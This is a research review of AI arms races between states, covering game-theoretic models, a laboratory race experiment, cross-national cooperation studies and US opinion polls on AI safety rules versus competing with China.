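Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π and is then worth V to the winner. Otherwise, both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the two states expect

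first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. The state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. In the range between these two values, which the paper calls the suicide region, states deploy even though they expect a loss.

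For example, if I is 10, π is 80 percent and D is 200, the suicide region covers values of V from 12.5 to 62.5. If V is 50, the state that deploys first expects −10 and the other expects −40, so each tries to go first, even though both would be better off if both waited and got 0. Doubling D to 400 extends the region to 112.5 without weakening the incentive to go first.

A state has more reason to rush if it thinks its rival is careless. If it thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, going first has an extra benefit equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. The paper calls this the saviour premium. With V at 50 and D at 200, going first is better than going second by 30 if both systems are 80 percent likely to be safe, and by 50 if the rival's is only 70 percent likely to be safe. Doubling D raises the second figure to 70, so the state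 is even keener to go first when the potential disaster is worse. Both states will hurry if each thinks it is more careful than the other.

Under the same formula, a state can do better by letting a more careful rival go first. If the rival's system is 90 percent likely to be safe and D is 400, going first leaves the state 10 worse off than going second. An agreement to share the gains could also end the rush. When the two systems are equally safe and V is 50, neither state gains by going first if the winner gives the other more than 37.5 percent of the value. An ally's promise to share is probably easier to believe than an adversary's.

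### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. These are the main assumptions behind racing, and the paper argues that they make racing self-defeating.

One danger is war. If the United States were about to gain the ability to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before it did. A rival would understand what was at stake, or it wouldn't be racing. The project would also be hard to keep secret, because satellites could see the enormous data centres and power supplies that it would probably need. A rival that expected to win the race might not attack, but it would expect to win only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

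Another danger is losing control of the AI system. A system would have to improve very quickly to gain a decisive advantage over rivals that also had advanced AI, and it would be hardest to control during that period. A system able to defeat the Chinese military might also be able to defeat the American one if nobody controlled it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as much power over other Americans as over foreigners.

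Katzke and Futerman allow that racing could be rational for a state. In one of their examples, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. Because the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, it builds.

If the rival were an ally whose safe win would do no harm, waiting would be better. If the ally had the same 10 percent risk of losing control, waiting would carry only a 2 percent chance of disaster. Waiting would also be better against China if the American system had more than a 20 percent chance of escaping control.

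Nevertheless, Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes the situation a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma). In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so, and even far from perfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

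Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or methods of training AI across many scattered sites, could also make a secret project harder for inspectors to find. Their argument applies only to a race for decisive power, so a government that wants a general technological lead over China could reject such a race and still compete in AI.

### Would a Chinese victory be worse than an American one?

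**The usual reason for preferring an American victory is that an authoritarian government with decisive power could make its rule permanent.** It could monitor everyone, end free elections and crush any attempt to remove it. Supporters of an American lead add that liberal democracies leave more room for dissent and for people to change their minds about moral questions, which would matter a great deal if the winner shaped the distant future. Entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their controls, though the Chinese Communist Party might do so once it no longer feared losing power. Even then, free speech would be worth less if it couldn't change anything.

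This comparison assumes that the United States would still be a liberal democracy after winning. Katzke and Futerman warn that control of superintelligence would make a coup much easier, and that a fast, secret project would escape democratic oversight. Suppose an American victory is worth 1 if democracy survives, and a Chinese victory is worth 0.1. If there is a 30 percent chance that the American winners would rule just as badly, an American victory is worth 0.73, and its advantage over a Chinese one falls from 0.9 to 0.63. That advantage is still large, but it justifies taking less risk to win.

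There are also arguments on both sides about which country would be more careful. Western researchers did most of the early work on how advanced AI could escape human control, and American employees and journalists can expose dangers. Officials in a one-party state may hide bad news from their superiors. But the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason for caution, because an AI that nobody controlled would threaten its hold on power. It already supervises Chinese companies closely, so it might be able to stop a dangerous project sooner than the American government could.

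The behaviour of the Chinese and US governments does not settle whether it matters who wins. President Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but that shows little about what China would do with a lead. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The White House accord of September 2026 is some evidence of concern about safety, though it is voluntary.

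Position in the race could matter more than nationality. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so if it took the lead, the lead would probably be narrow and leave little time for safety work, even if China wanted to do it. The United States could more easily slow down, but only if it kept a large lead and chose to use it that way.

A rival's carelessness may also be easier to change than its hostility. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have the same reason to share methods for controlling AI, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

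## Laboratory experiments

The models assume that competitors work out their best choice or copy whoever earns most. Experiments can show what people do when their own money depends on the outcome. The experiment closest to an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and their main analysis covers 338 of them.

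Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing the other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, as in *Humans Are More Diverse*. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

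Each round also paid a small income. Two safe companies earned 1 unit each and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the safe one earned 0.6. But choosing Unsafe carried a private risk. Only a company that won or tied faced this risk, which was that a setback could wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the participant's group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner that had been unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

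### How the game changes with the risk

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and each player makes the same choice throughout. Two safe players tie, so each gets half the prize plus 1 unit per round, or 59 in total. An unsafe player facing a safe rival wins the whole prize plus 2.4 units per round, or 121.6 in total, but keeps it only if there is no setback. The table shows average earnings.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
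|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, being unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt. At 60 percent, a player should be safe only if the rival is more than 68 percent likely to be safe, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma at maximum risks between about 13 and 51 percent, but no group faced a risk in that range.

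Real players could change their choice every round, which makes safety harder to sustain. A player who is unsafe just once against a rival that is always safe wins the race by half a step, and the chance of a setback is then only a ninth of the maximum. Even when that maximum is 90 percent, the player earns about 99 on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. At that maximum, a single unsafe choice stops being attractive only if the rival retaliates.

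### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected those who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often. But from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their gambles did not predict their choices in the race.

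The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One caption reverses the difference, but the group averages are clear.) The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison of participants that treats the two players in a pair as independent, but not in regressions that account for the pairing and players' backgrounds. The added group also had a larger share of South Africans, at 69 percent compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

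The main findings come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after their predictions failed. The clearest finding is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 65 percent.

Race position was more weakly associated with unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead would lower a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 43 or 44 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two full versions of this analysis, and the result was significant only in the one that also accounted for each player's first choice, and then only barely (p = 0.048).

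After a round in which they had been unsafe, however, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely than laggards to be unsafe again. A simpler analysis that combines all these situations also links being ahead with slightly more unsafe play, though not significantly. So the evidence that laggards are less safe comes mainly from rounds that followed two safe choices, which were a minority of rounds.

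### Did falling behind cause unsafe choices?

The title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, but nobody assigned participants to be behind. Everyone started level, and a player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the opponent. A player's position therefore resulted from both players' earlier choices, and whatever led to those choices may also have affected what they did next.

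The opponent's last move raises a similar problem. Suppose Anna chooses Unsafe in nearly every round out of habit, and Ben copies her. Ben's last move would predict Anna's next one, even though he has no influence on her. Participants who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, which suggests that lasting habits played some part. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

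The registered analysis, reported in a supplement, allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play. In this analysis, the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls by half, to 0.28, and neither it nor the coefficient for position is statistically significant. Some of the apparent response to the opponent may therefore arise because some pairs played less safely than others throughout.

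The rules also gave players who were behind a financial reason to be unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe, earn 1.4 units more per round and risk nothing. By contrast, for a player certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each extra unsafe choice added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units. In a real race, a company that causes a disaster suffers from it even if it is in second place. Participants might therefore have behaved as the title describes because it earned them more, without any fear of falling behind.

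The claim about laggards is still plausible. It agrees with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win, though their own experiment supports the claim only modestly.

They also built a reduced evolutionary model of the race, similar to Han's earlier work on developers that copy one another. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When virtual players strongly favour whatever earns more, the most common strategy is always Unsafe at maximum risks below about 20 percent, the copier that starts with Unsafe between 20 and 60 percent, and the copier that starts with Safe above that.

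At 90 percent, starting safe works partly because losing the race can earn more than tying. Against a rival that is always unsafe, the copier stays half a step behind for the whole race, avoids any setback and earns about 17 units in nine rounds. If it had been unsafe from the start, it would have tied and earned about 7 units on average.

That version of the model predicts almost no unsafe choices at 90 percent, but real participants were unsafe more than half the time. To get closer to the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the virtual players nearly indifferent to money. In the best-fitting version, a player that compares itself with one earning 10 units more adopts the other's strategy 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by pure chance. If all four strategies were equally common, players would be unsafe exactly half the time, so a model driven mostly by chance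 will come fairly close to the observed 56 to 64 percent. No strategy in the model depends on who is ahead, so the model's fit is no evidence about how players respond to falling behind.

The experiment's main limit for studying rival identity is that opponents were anonymous. Participants came from about 46 countries, but nobody learned where their opponent lived, and the instructions described every opponent as a company. In every game, both players had complete information about each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress. The researchers varied only the maximum risk. The results are evidence about how people respond to a rival's conduct and position, but they leave open whether people would respond more strongly to the same conduct by an adversary than by an ally.

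### Games in which players know each other's nationality

Experiments outside AI do reveal where the other player comes from. In one of the largest, *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), 18,411 people played a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player started with 10 units and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. If both gave everything, each finished with 20 units, compared with 10 if neither gave anything. Participants made 12 decisions, each with a different partner: a compatriot, a foreigner from a named country or someone of unstated nationality.

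People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations overall (0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China). People favoured compatriots just as much in private as when they expected their decisions to appear online. Most decisions involved imaginary money, but some participants in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money and behaved no differently. An earlier trust experiment in Britain and South Korea, part of *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017), also found as much favouritism with real payments as without.

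Romano and colleagues conclude that people favoured compatriots but did not punish foreigners. If that carried over to AI, an American company might be a little more considerate towards another American company than towards any foreign one, but it would treat a British and a Chinese company alike. The experiment was not a good test of that last point. Its main analysis combines all foreign partners, who came from a list of 16 places that included Canada, Germany and India but not mainland China or Russia, the countries that Americans would be most likely to regard as adversaries. The bias was no larger between culturally distant countries than between similar ones, but culturally distant countries are not necessarily hostile to each other.

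Other experiments show that people do distinguish among foreigners. Dorrough and Glöckner (2016), in *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation*, had representative samples from six countries play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing only each other's nationality. Participants in different countries largely agreed about which nationalities would cooperate, and these expectations predicted their own choices better than anything else. But the nationalities they expected to cooperate most tended to cooperate less. Cooperation also depended on the particular pair of countries and the difference in wealth between them, but not on the distance between the countries.

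A similar pattern appears when one player can take another's money. *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2022) reports an experiment with 12,863 people from 51 countries. An attacker and a defender each received 10 units and could spend them on a contest, losing whatever they spent. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had kept.

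Defenders spent more against people from rich countries and from countries with a long record of military disputes. A country's wealth and dispute record explained 73 percent of the variation in how strongly people from other countries defended themselves against its citizens, but neither predicted how aggressively those citizens attacked. Overall, people defended themselves less against the nationalities that attacked most.

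Identity therefore affected behaviour in these games largely by changing what players expected each other to do, and those expectations were often wrong. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if the other player also cooperates, a false stereotype could be enough to start a race.

### American and Chinese players

Kuroda, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*, tested cooperation within and between the United States and China, the pair of countries that matters most for AI. They had 321 students at Chapman University and 306 at Wuhan University play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each student learned only whether their partner was in the same country or the other one. The table shows how many cooperated.

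| | Partner in own country | Partner in the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the United States | 57% | 54% |
| Students in China | 47% | 47% |

Neither group treated foreign partners significantly differently than partners from their own country. But with about 150 students in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. By contrast, in an earlier study, *Cooperation and Culture* (1998), Hemesath and Pomponio found that Chinese and American students both cooperated less often with a foreign partner. Their American participants were on a study-abroad programme, and students played several times with different partners, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

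Kuroda and colleagues also asked students how much cooperation they expected. Those in China expected 54 percent of their American partners to cooperate, which was almost exactly right. Those in the United States expected 57 percent of their Chinese partners to cooperate, but only 47 percent did. At least among these students, political rivalry had not led to undue suspicion. The Chinese students' likelihood of cooperating rose by 1.2 percentage points for each extra point of cooperation they expected, about twice the 0.6-point rise among the Americans.

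When facing a foreign partner, students who thought highly of their own country cooperated less, and those who thought highly of the partner's country cooperated more. This is some evidence that feelings about a rival affect choices. But the game itself may have changed the students' attitudes, since they reported them afterward. Chinese students who had just played with an American rated the United States higher (3.0 out of 5) than those who had played with a compatriot (2.7).

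Experiments with groups in open conflict give mixed results, which can evidently depend on the choice of game. *In Wrong Anticipation* (Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) had 400 students in Germany, Israel and Palestine play an investment game and found no systematic discrimination against foreigners, even between Israelis and Palestinians, though players did misjudge what people from other countries would do. Kuroda and colleagues cite another experiment by some of the same researchers, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation fell when Israelis played with Palestinians.

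### People can compete harder with their own side

Contests can reverse the usual preference for compatriots. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) compared spending against compatriots with spending against everyone else in the 51-country contest. Participants spent more on both attack and defence when the opponent came from their own country, by roughly a third of a unit out of 10, although the researchers had expected them to go easier on compatriots. Participants also spent more against people from nearby and culturally similar countries than against people from distant ones.

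In a follow-up in Britain, the same people trusted compatriots with more money in one game and attacked them harder in another. Favouring compatriots more strongly in the first game did not predict how harshly someone treated them in the second. The tendency to attack compatriots harder was stronger among participants who felt they competed with them for scarce resources. Such competition may explain the tendency, since people usually compete for jobs, housing and status with those around them.

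A version in Kenya comes closer to comparing an adversary with an ordinary outsider. Some participants were Luo or Kikuyu, two communities with a history of violent conflict, and others were Kamba or Luhya, whose relations have been more peaceful. Participants again spent more against members of their own community, though this was statistically significant only for defence. A history of conflict made no difference.

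An AI race resembles the prisoner's dilemma in that mutual restraint benefits both sides, and the contest in that one side's win is the other's loss. If the contest is the better guide, an American laboratory might cut more corners when racing an American rival it competes with for staff and customers than when racing a more distant Chinese one. The results of cooperation games suggest the opposite. Participants in these experiments faced no risk of disaster and were not asked to give up precautions, and all the effects were small, so we can't tell from them which guide is better.

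### The missing experiment

No AI race experiment has yet varied the rival's country. A survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* named China as America's rival in an AI arms race, but it varied the arguments people read, not the rival.

The race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed would be a good starting point. An experimenter could recruit American participants, pair them at random with real opponents in the United States, Britain or China, and tell them their opponent's country. Comparing safety investment against American and British opponents would show the effect of facing a foreign rival, and comparing it against British and Chinese opponents would show how much the particular foreign country matters. Participants could divide 10 units between speed and safety in each round, which would measure safety investment more finely than a choice between two options.

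The first round would give the clearest result, because participants have not yet seen the opponent act. In later rounds, the effect of the opponent's nationality would be harder to separate from the effect of its conduct, since Chinese and British players may behave differently. To separate the two, the experimenter could ask participants in advance how they would divide their units if the opponent had just been careful, and how they would divide them if it had just been careless. If the answers still differed by the opponent's nationality, expectations about that move could not explain the difference, though expectations about later moves could.

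Starting positions should also be random, so that some players begin a step or two behind without choosing to. This is practical, since Kassab and Xie (2025) varied players' starting positions in a laboratory patent race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. A setback should be able to hit the loser as well as the winner, so that falling behind no longer protects a player from that risk. Some pairs could also face a shared risk of both players losing all their earnings, since most of the models describe that kind of disaster.

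An experiment could vary enmity separately from nationality by letting the winner take some of the loser's earnings in half the races, which would make losing worse whoever the opponent is. If participants invested less in safety under that rule, but invested equally against British and Chinese opponents, the stakes would matter more to safety than the opponent's nationality.

The experiment would need about 325 participants for each nationality of opponent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, the size of the bias in the 42-country study. With groups of about 100, like those of Fernández Domingos and Han, the chance would be only about one in three. Testing whether a rival's name matters more to laggards than to leaders could take four times as many people.

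Kuroda and colleagues ran separate sessions in each country and matched partners afterwards, which works for a single decision but not for a race in which players respond to each other. Players in such a race would have to take part at the same time, which is difficult to schedule when an afternoon in California is early morning in Wuhan. Participants might resent losing to a Chinese opponent, but they would have no reason to fear what China would do with the winnings.

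## Surveys that mention a rival country

Pollsters can ask about China by name, and respondents may really fear what it would do if it won an AI race, but they give up nothing by answering.

What pollsters can learn about rivals depends on which words they change. Suppose they ask whether the United States should build a powerful but risky AI system. Adding "if other countries are building one" tells respondents that a rival exists. Naming China to half of them and Britain to the other half varies the rival's identity. Naming China to everyone but warning only half of them about a possible war varies how the race is described. Surveys about AI almost never vary the rival's identity.

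### Whether a rival exists

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 percent were in favour and 48 percent against. When Gallup asked about a case where other nations developed them first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent against. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology.

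The question that Vigers and Lall describe mentions only other nations, although Axios' headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, names China. Some respondents probably thought of China, while others may have thought of Russia or of no country in particular. The 14-point rise is therefore a response to the existence of a competitor. Gallup also seems to have asked the same people both questions, and some may have changed their answer because the follow-up seemed to invite it. A survey experiment would have avoided this problem.

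In 2018, Brookings, a research institute in Washington, surveyed adult internet users and used the more hostile word "adversaries". Thirty percent thought AI should be developed for warfare, and 45 percent thought the United States should do so if adversaries already were. This 15-point rise is almost the same as Gallup's. The surveys are too different for a close comparison, but there is no sign that the more hostile word made a large difference.

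*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment, part of a survey of 2,500 Americans, in which people were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. The paper concludes that concern for security can override opposition to these weapons. But fear of attack would not easily explain why an ally's programme has this effect. Respondents may also have taken other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons work, or that American restraint would achieve little.

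Competition from other countries did not change the respondents' support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. The weapons questions measure willingness to enter a race, not willingness to cut safety to win it. A person can want the United States to match a rival's weapons and still want years of testing first. The questions also mix attitudes toward autonomy with attitudes toward weapons in general. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued on the blog Duck of Minerva, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, whatever they think of autonomy.

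### Which rival it is

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over Metal*, did vary the opponent. They ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which respondents considered the use of autonomous weapons against either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of enemy had no significant effect on support. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected people similarly in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. Earlier experiments had mostly asked Americans about terrorists, which may have inflated approval, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

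The experiment compared two hostile enemies, a terrorist group and an aggressive state, and included no friendly country, so it was very different from comparing China with Britain. Neither enemy was named, so respondents could not draw on what they knew or felt about a real country. The enemy was also the target of the weapons, whereas a rival in an AI race is developing the technology too. Respondents did not have to choose between speed and safety. The result is evidence that people don't always distinguish between enemies, but it doesn't show whether they distinguish an enemy from an ally.

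Researchers can name real countries in such scenarios fairly easily. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* describes an experiment on other kinds of weapons, in which more than 1,000 Americans read about hypothetical strikes where the United States supported Japan against either Russia or China.

Americans see Russia and China differently. In a February 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), 41 percent called Russia an enemy. For China, 44 percent chose "not friendly but not enemies", and at most a third called it an enemy. Some respondents asked about "adversaries" will therefore think of Russia and others of China. Views of allies can also change quickly. The share calling Canada a close ally fell from 62 percent in September 2023 to 45 percent in March 2025, and was 49 percent in February 2026, so researchers who use Canada as their example of an ally can't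 assume that everyone sees it as one.

Attitudes to particular countries are correlated with views of military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of these uses, as were people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States. These correlations don't establish causation, since people who distrust Russia may differ from others in many ways. Two more general attitudes, a belief that AI is beneficial and a hawkish view of military force, predicted support better.

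Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as strategically necessary despite its risks. If so, persuading people that AI is dangerous might not make them more cautious about a race.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults that comes closer to separating the wish to lead from the wish to keep China from leading. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important it was that the United States lead the world in AI, and how concerned they would be if China did. Thirty-seven percent answered 10 to the first question and 38 percent to the second. On both questions, 72 percent answered 6 or higher. RAND, a research organisation, funded the survey from its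 operating income and gifts from philanthropists.

People who said they were more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars attached more importance to American leadership, but they were no more or less concerned about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that concern about Chinese leadership comes from broader views of China and not from fears about AI specifically.

That interpretation is reasonable, and RAND's result is some of the best polling evidence that the rival's identity matters. But someone can know little about chatbots and still worry about Chinese weapons or surveillance that use AI. RAND also didn't ask how concerned people would be if Britain, Japan or an unnamed country took the lead. If the answers were similar, much of the concern would be about losing the lead to anyone.

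A pollster could cheaply test whether naming a particular rival changes people's answers. If Gallup had randomly assigned its 3,128 respondents to versions of the question that mentioned "other nations", "Britain" or "China", it would have had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points between any two groups.

### How the race is described

In the American survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe that GovAI published in 2019, everyone first read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and other uses. Some people read nothing more. Others also read one of three short news articles:

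- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

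Only the article quoting Musk changed opinion, reducing agreement with the statement about military investment by 27 percent. The article about staying ahead had little effect, perhaps because it added nothing to what everyone had just read about an arms race with China. The Hawking article's small effect is harder to explain, since it gave the same warning of war. The messenger or the tone may have mattered more than the warning. Testing three articles against two statements also gave six chances for an effect to appear by luck.

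Most people did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Strong support in polls for competing with China therefore doesn't imply opposition to agreements with it.

Another part of the survey did vary which country was named, but the question was about capability. Some respondents rated American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and others rated Chinese research. Forty-six percent rated American research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 percent for Chinese research.

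Many Americans still think China is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were level, and 33 percent were not sure. Chinese models have in fact trailed American ones. Exaggerating a rival's progress can push a country to hurry, as in the missile race of the 1950s.

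Pew Research Center found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (54 percent versus 34 percent), but less likely to think China was ahead (30 percent versus 43 percent). A belief that China is winning therefore cannot explain why more Republicans than Democrats consider leading important.

### Safety rules at the cost of a lead

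In the polls closest to safety investment, respondents choose between safety rules and faster development. These polls measure support for rules that a government would impose, and the answers depend heavily on which downside of safety is mentioned in the question.

In its 2025 survey with SCSP, Gallup asked respondents to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent chose the rules, including 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent chose speed. The question named no rival, although 85 percent of respondents agreed that countries were competing to develop the most advanced AI, and 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have better AI than other countries.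 But slower development is a mild drawback when the question doesn't say who would overtake the United States. "Data security" may also have attracted people who care more about their privacy than about dangerous AI.

The result is more than a year old. In 2025, 30 percent of those who preferred the rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56 percent of those who preferred speed. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that trust in AI was still low and largely unchanged.

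Change Research, a polling firm, has asked voters whether they would accept larger sacrifices for safety. In March 2025, it asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, it asked 2,702 about stricter rules that might cede the American lead in AI to China. A majority preferred stricter rules both times, as Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Swartz works for the firm and mentions no outside sponsor for either poll.

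The new wording almost amounts to replacing an unnamed rival with a named one, but the polls were a year apart, and losing a national lead is a different downside from making companies less competitive. Swartz also reports majorities without exact percentages, so naming China could have noticeably reduced support for the rules without reversing the result.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) designed and ran a poll of 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in online panels. AIPI did not directly ask whether safety was worth falling behind China. In the closest question, reported in *AI Toplines* (2026), it first told respondents that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors" and that some officials now worried about releasing the most advanced models without review. Sixty-nine percent preferred to focus on safety review and 19 percent on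 developing AI quickly.

AIPI also asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards. The question included the opponents' argument that such agreements could slow American progress while "adversaries like China" continued without restrictions. Fifty-five percent supported the standards and 26 percent opposed them.

The closest result came from a poll of 1,000 registered voters that RMG Research conducted for Napolitan News Service (2026) in March. It asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow "countries like China" to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 percent of respondents, and strict regulation was for 33 percent.

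| Poll | Argument against safety rules | For safety | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 71 points |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026, safety review | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 50 points |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026, shared standards | China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 29 points |
| Napolitan News Service, 2026 | China might become world leader | 43% | 33% | 10 points |

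Safety's lead is smaller in the questions that name China, but the difference can't all be attributed to the mention of China. The question about shared standards also included a warning that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies. The Napolitan question described a bad result of strict regulation but none of limited regulation. The polls also surveyed different groups of people and covered different policies.

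Wording can make a large difference even within a single poll. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions about federal oversight, on which support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Only the question about safety review gave foreign competition as a reason for speed, and its 69 percent support was the third highest. So support can vary by 19 points with little influence from the mention of a foreign rival. The difference between Gallup's 80 percent and Napolitan's 43 percent is about twice as large, so naming China may have had an effect, but the difference doesn't establish one.

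An older poll by America's New Majority Project gives better evidence that the argument about China has some effect. Sixty-six percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits weakened when the poll mentioned that limits could let China become the world leader, though rapid development remained a minority position. Because the argument introduced China and the loss of the lead together, support might have weakened as much if the new leader had been Britain.

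Mentioning an adversary can also help the case for rules. In AIPI's poll, 64 percent supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with "China, Russia, and other adversary nations", and 16 percent opposed them. Voters also supported, by 70 to 14 percent, requiring AI companies to protect their systems against foreign governments, despite a warning that this could be costly and slow development. People who fear a rival may therefore want more spending on security against theft, even if the same fear makes them less patient with other precautions.

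Survey sponsors sometimes have a direct interest in the results. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The poll found that AI safeguards were more popular than leading China in technology, but people can support both goals, so the result doesn't show which they would give up. The question in AIPI's 2024 poll was closer to a real choice. TIME reported that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead without domestic regulation in order to compete with China.

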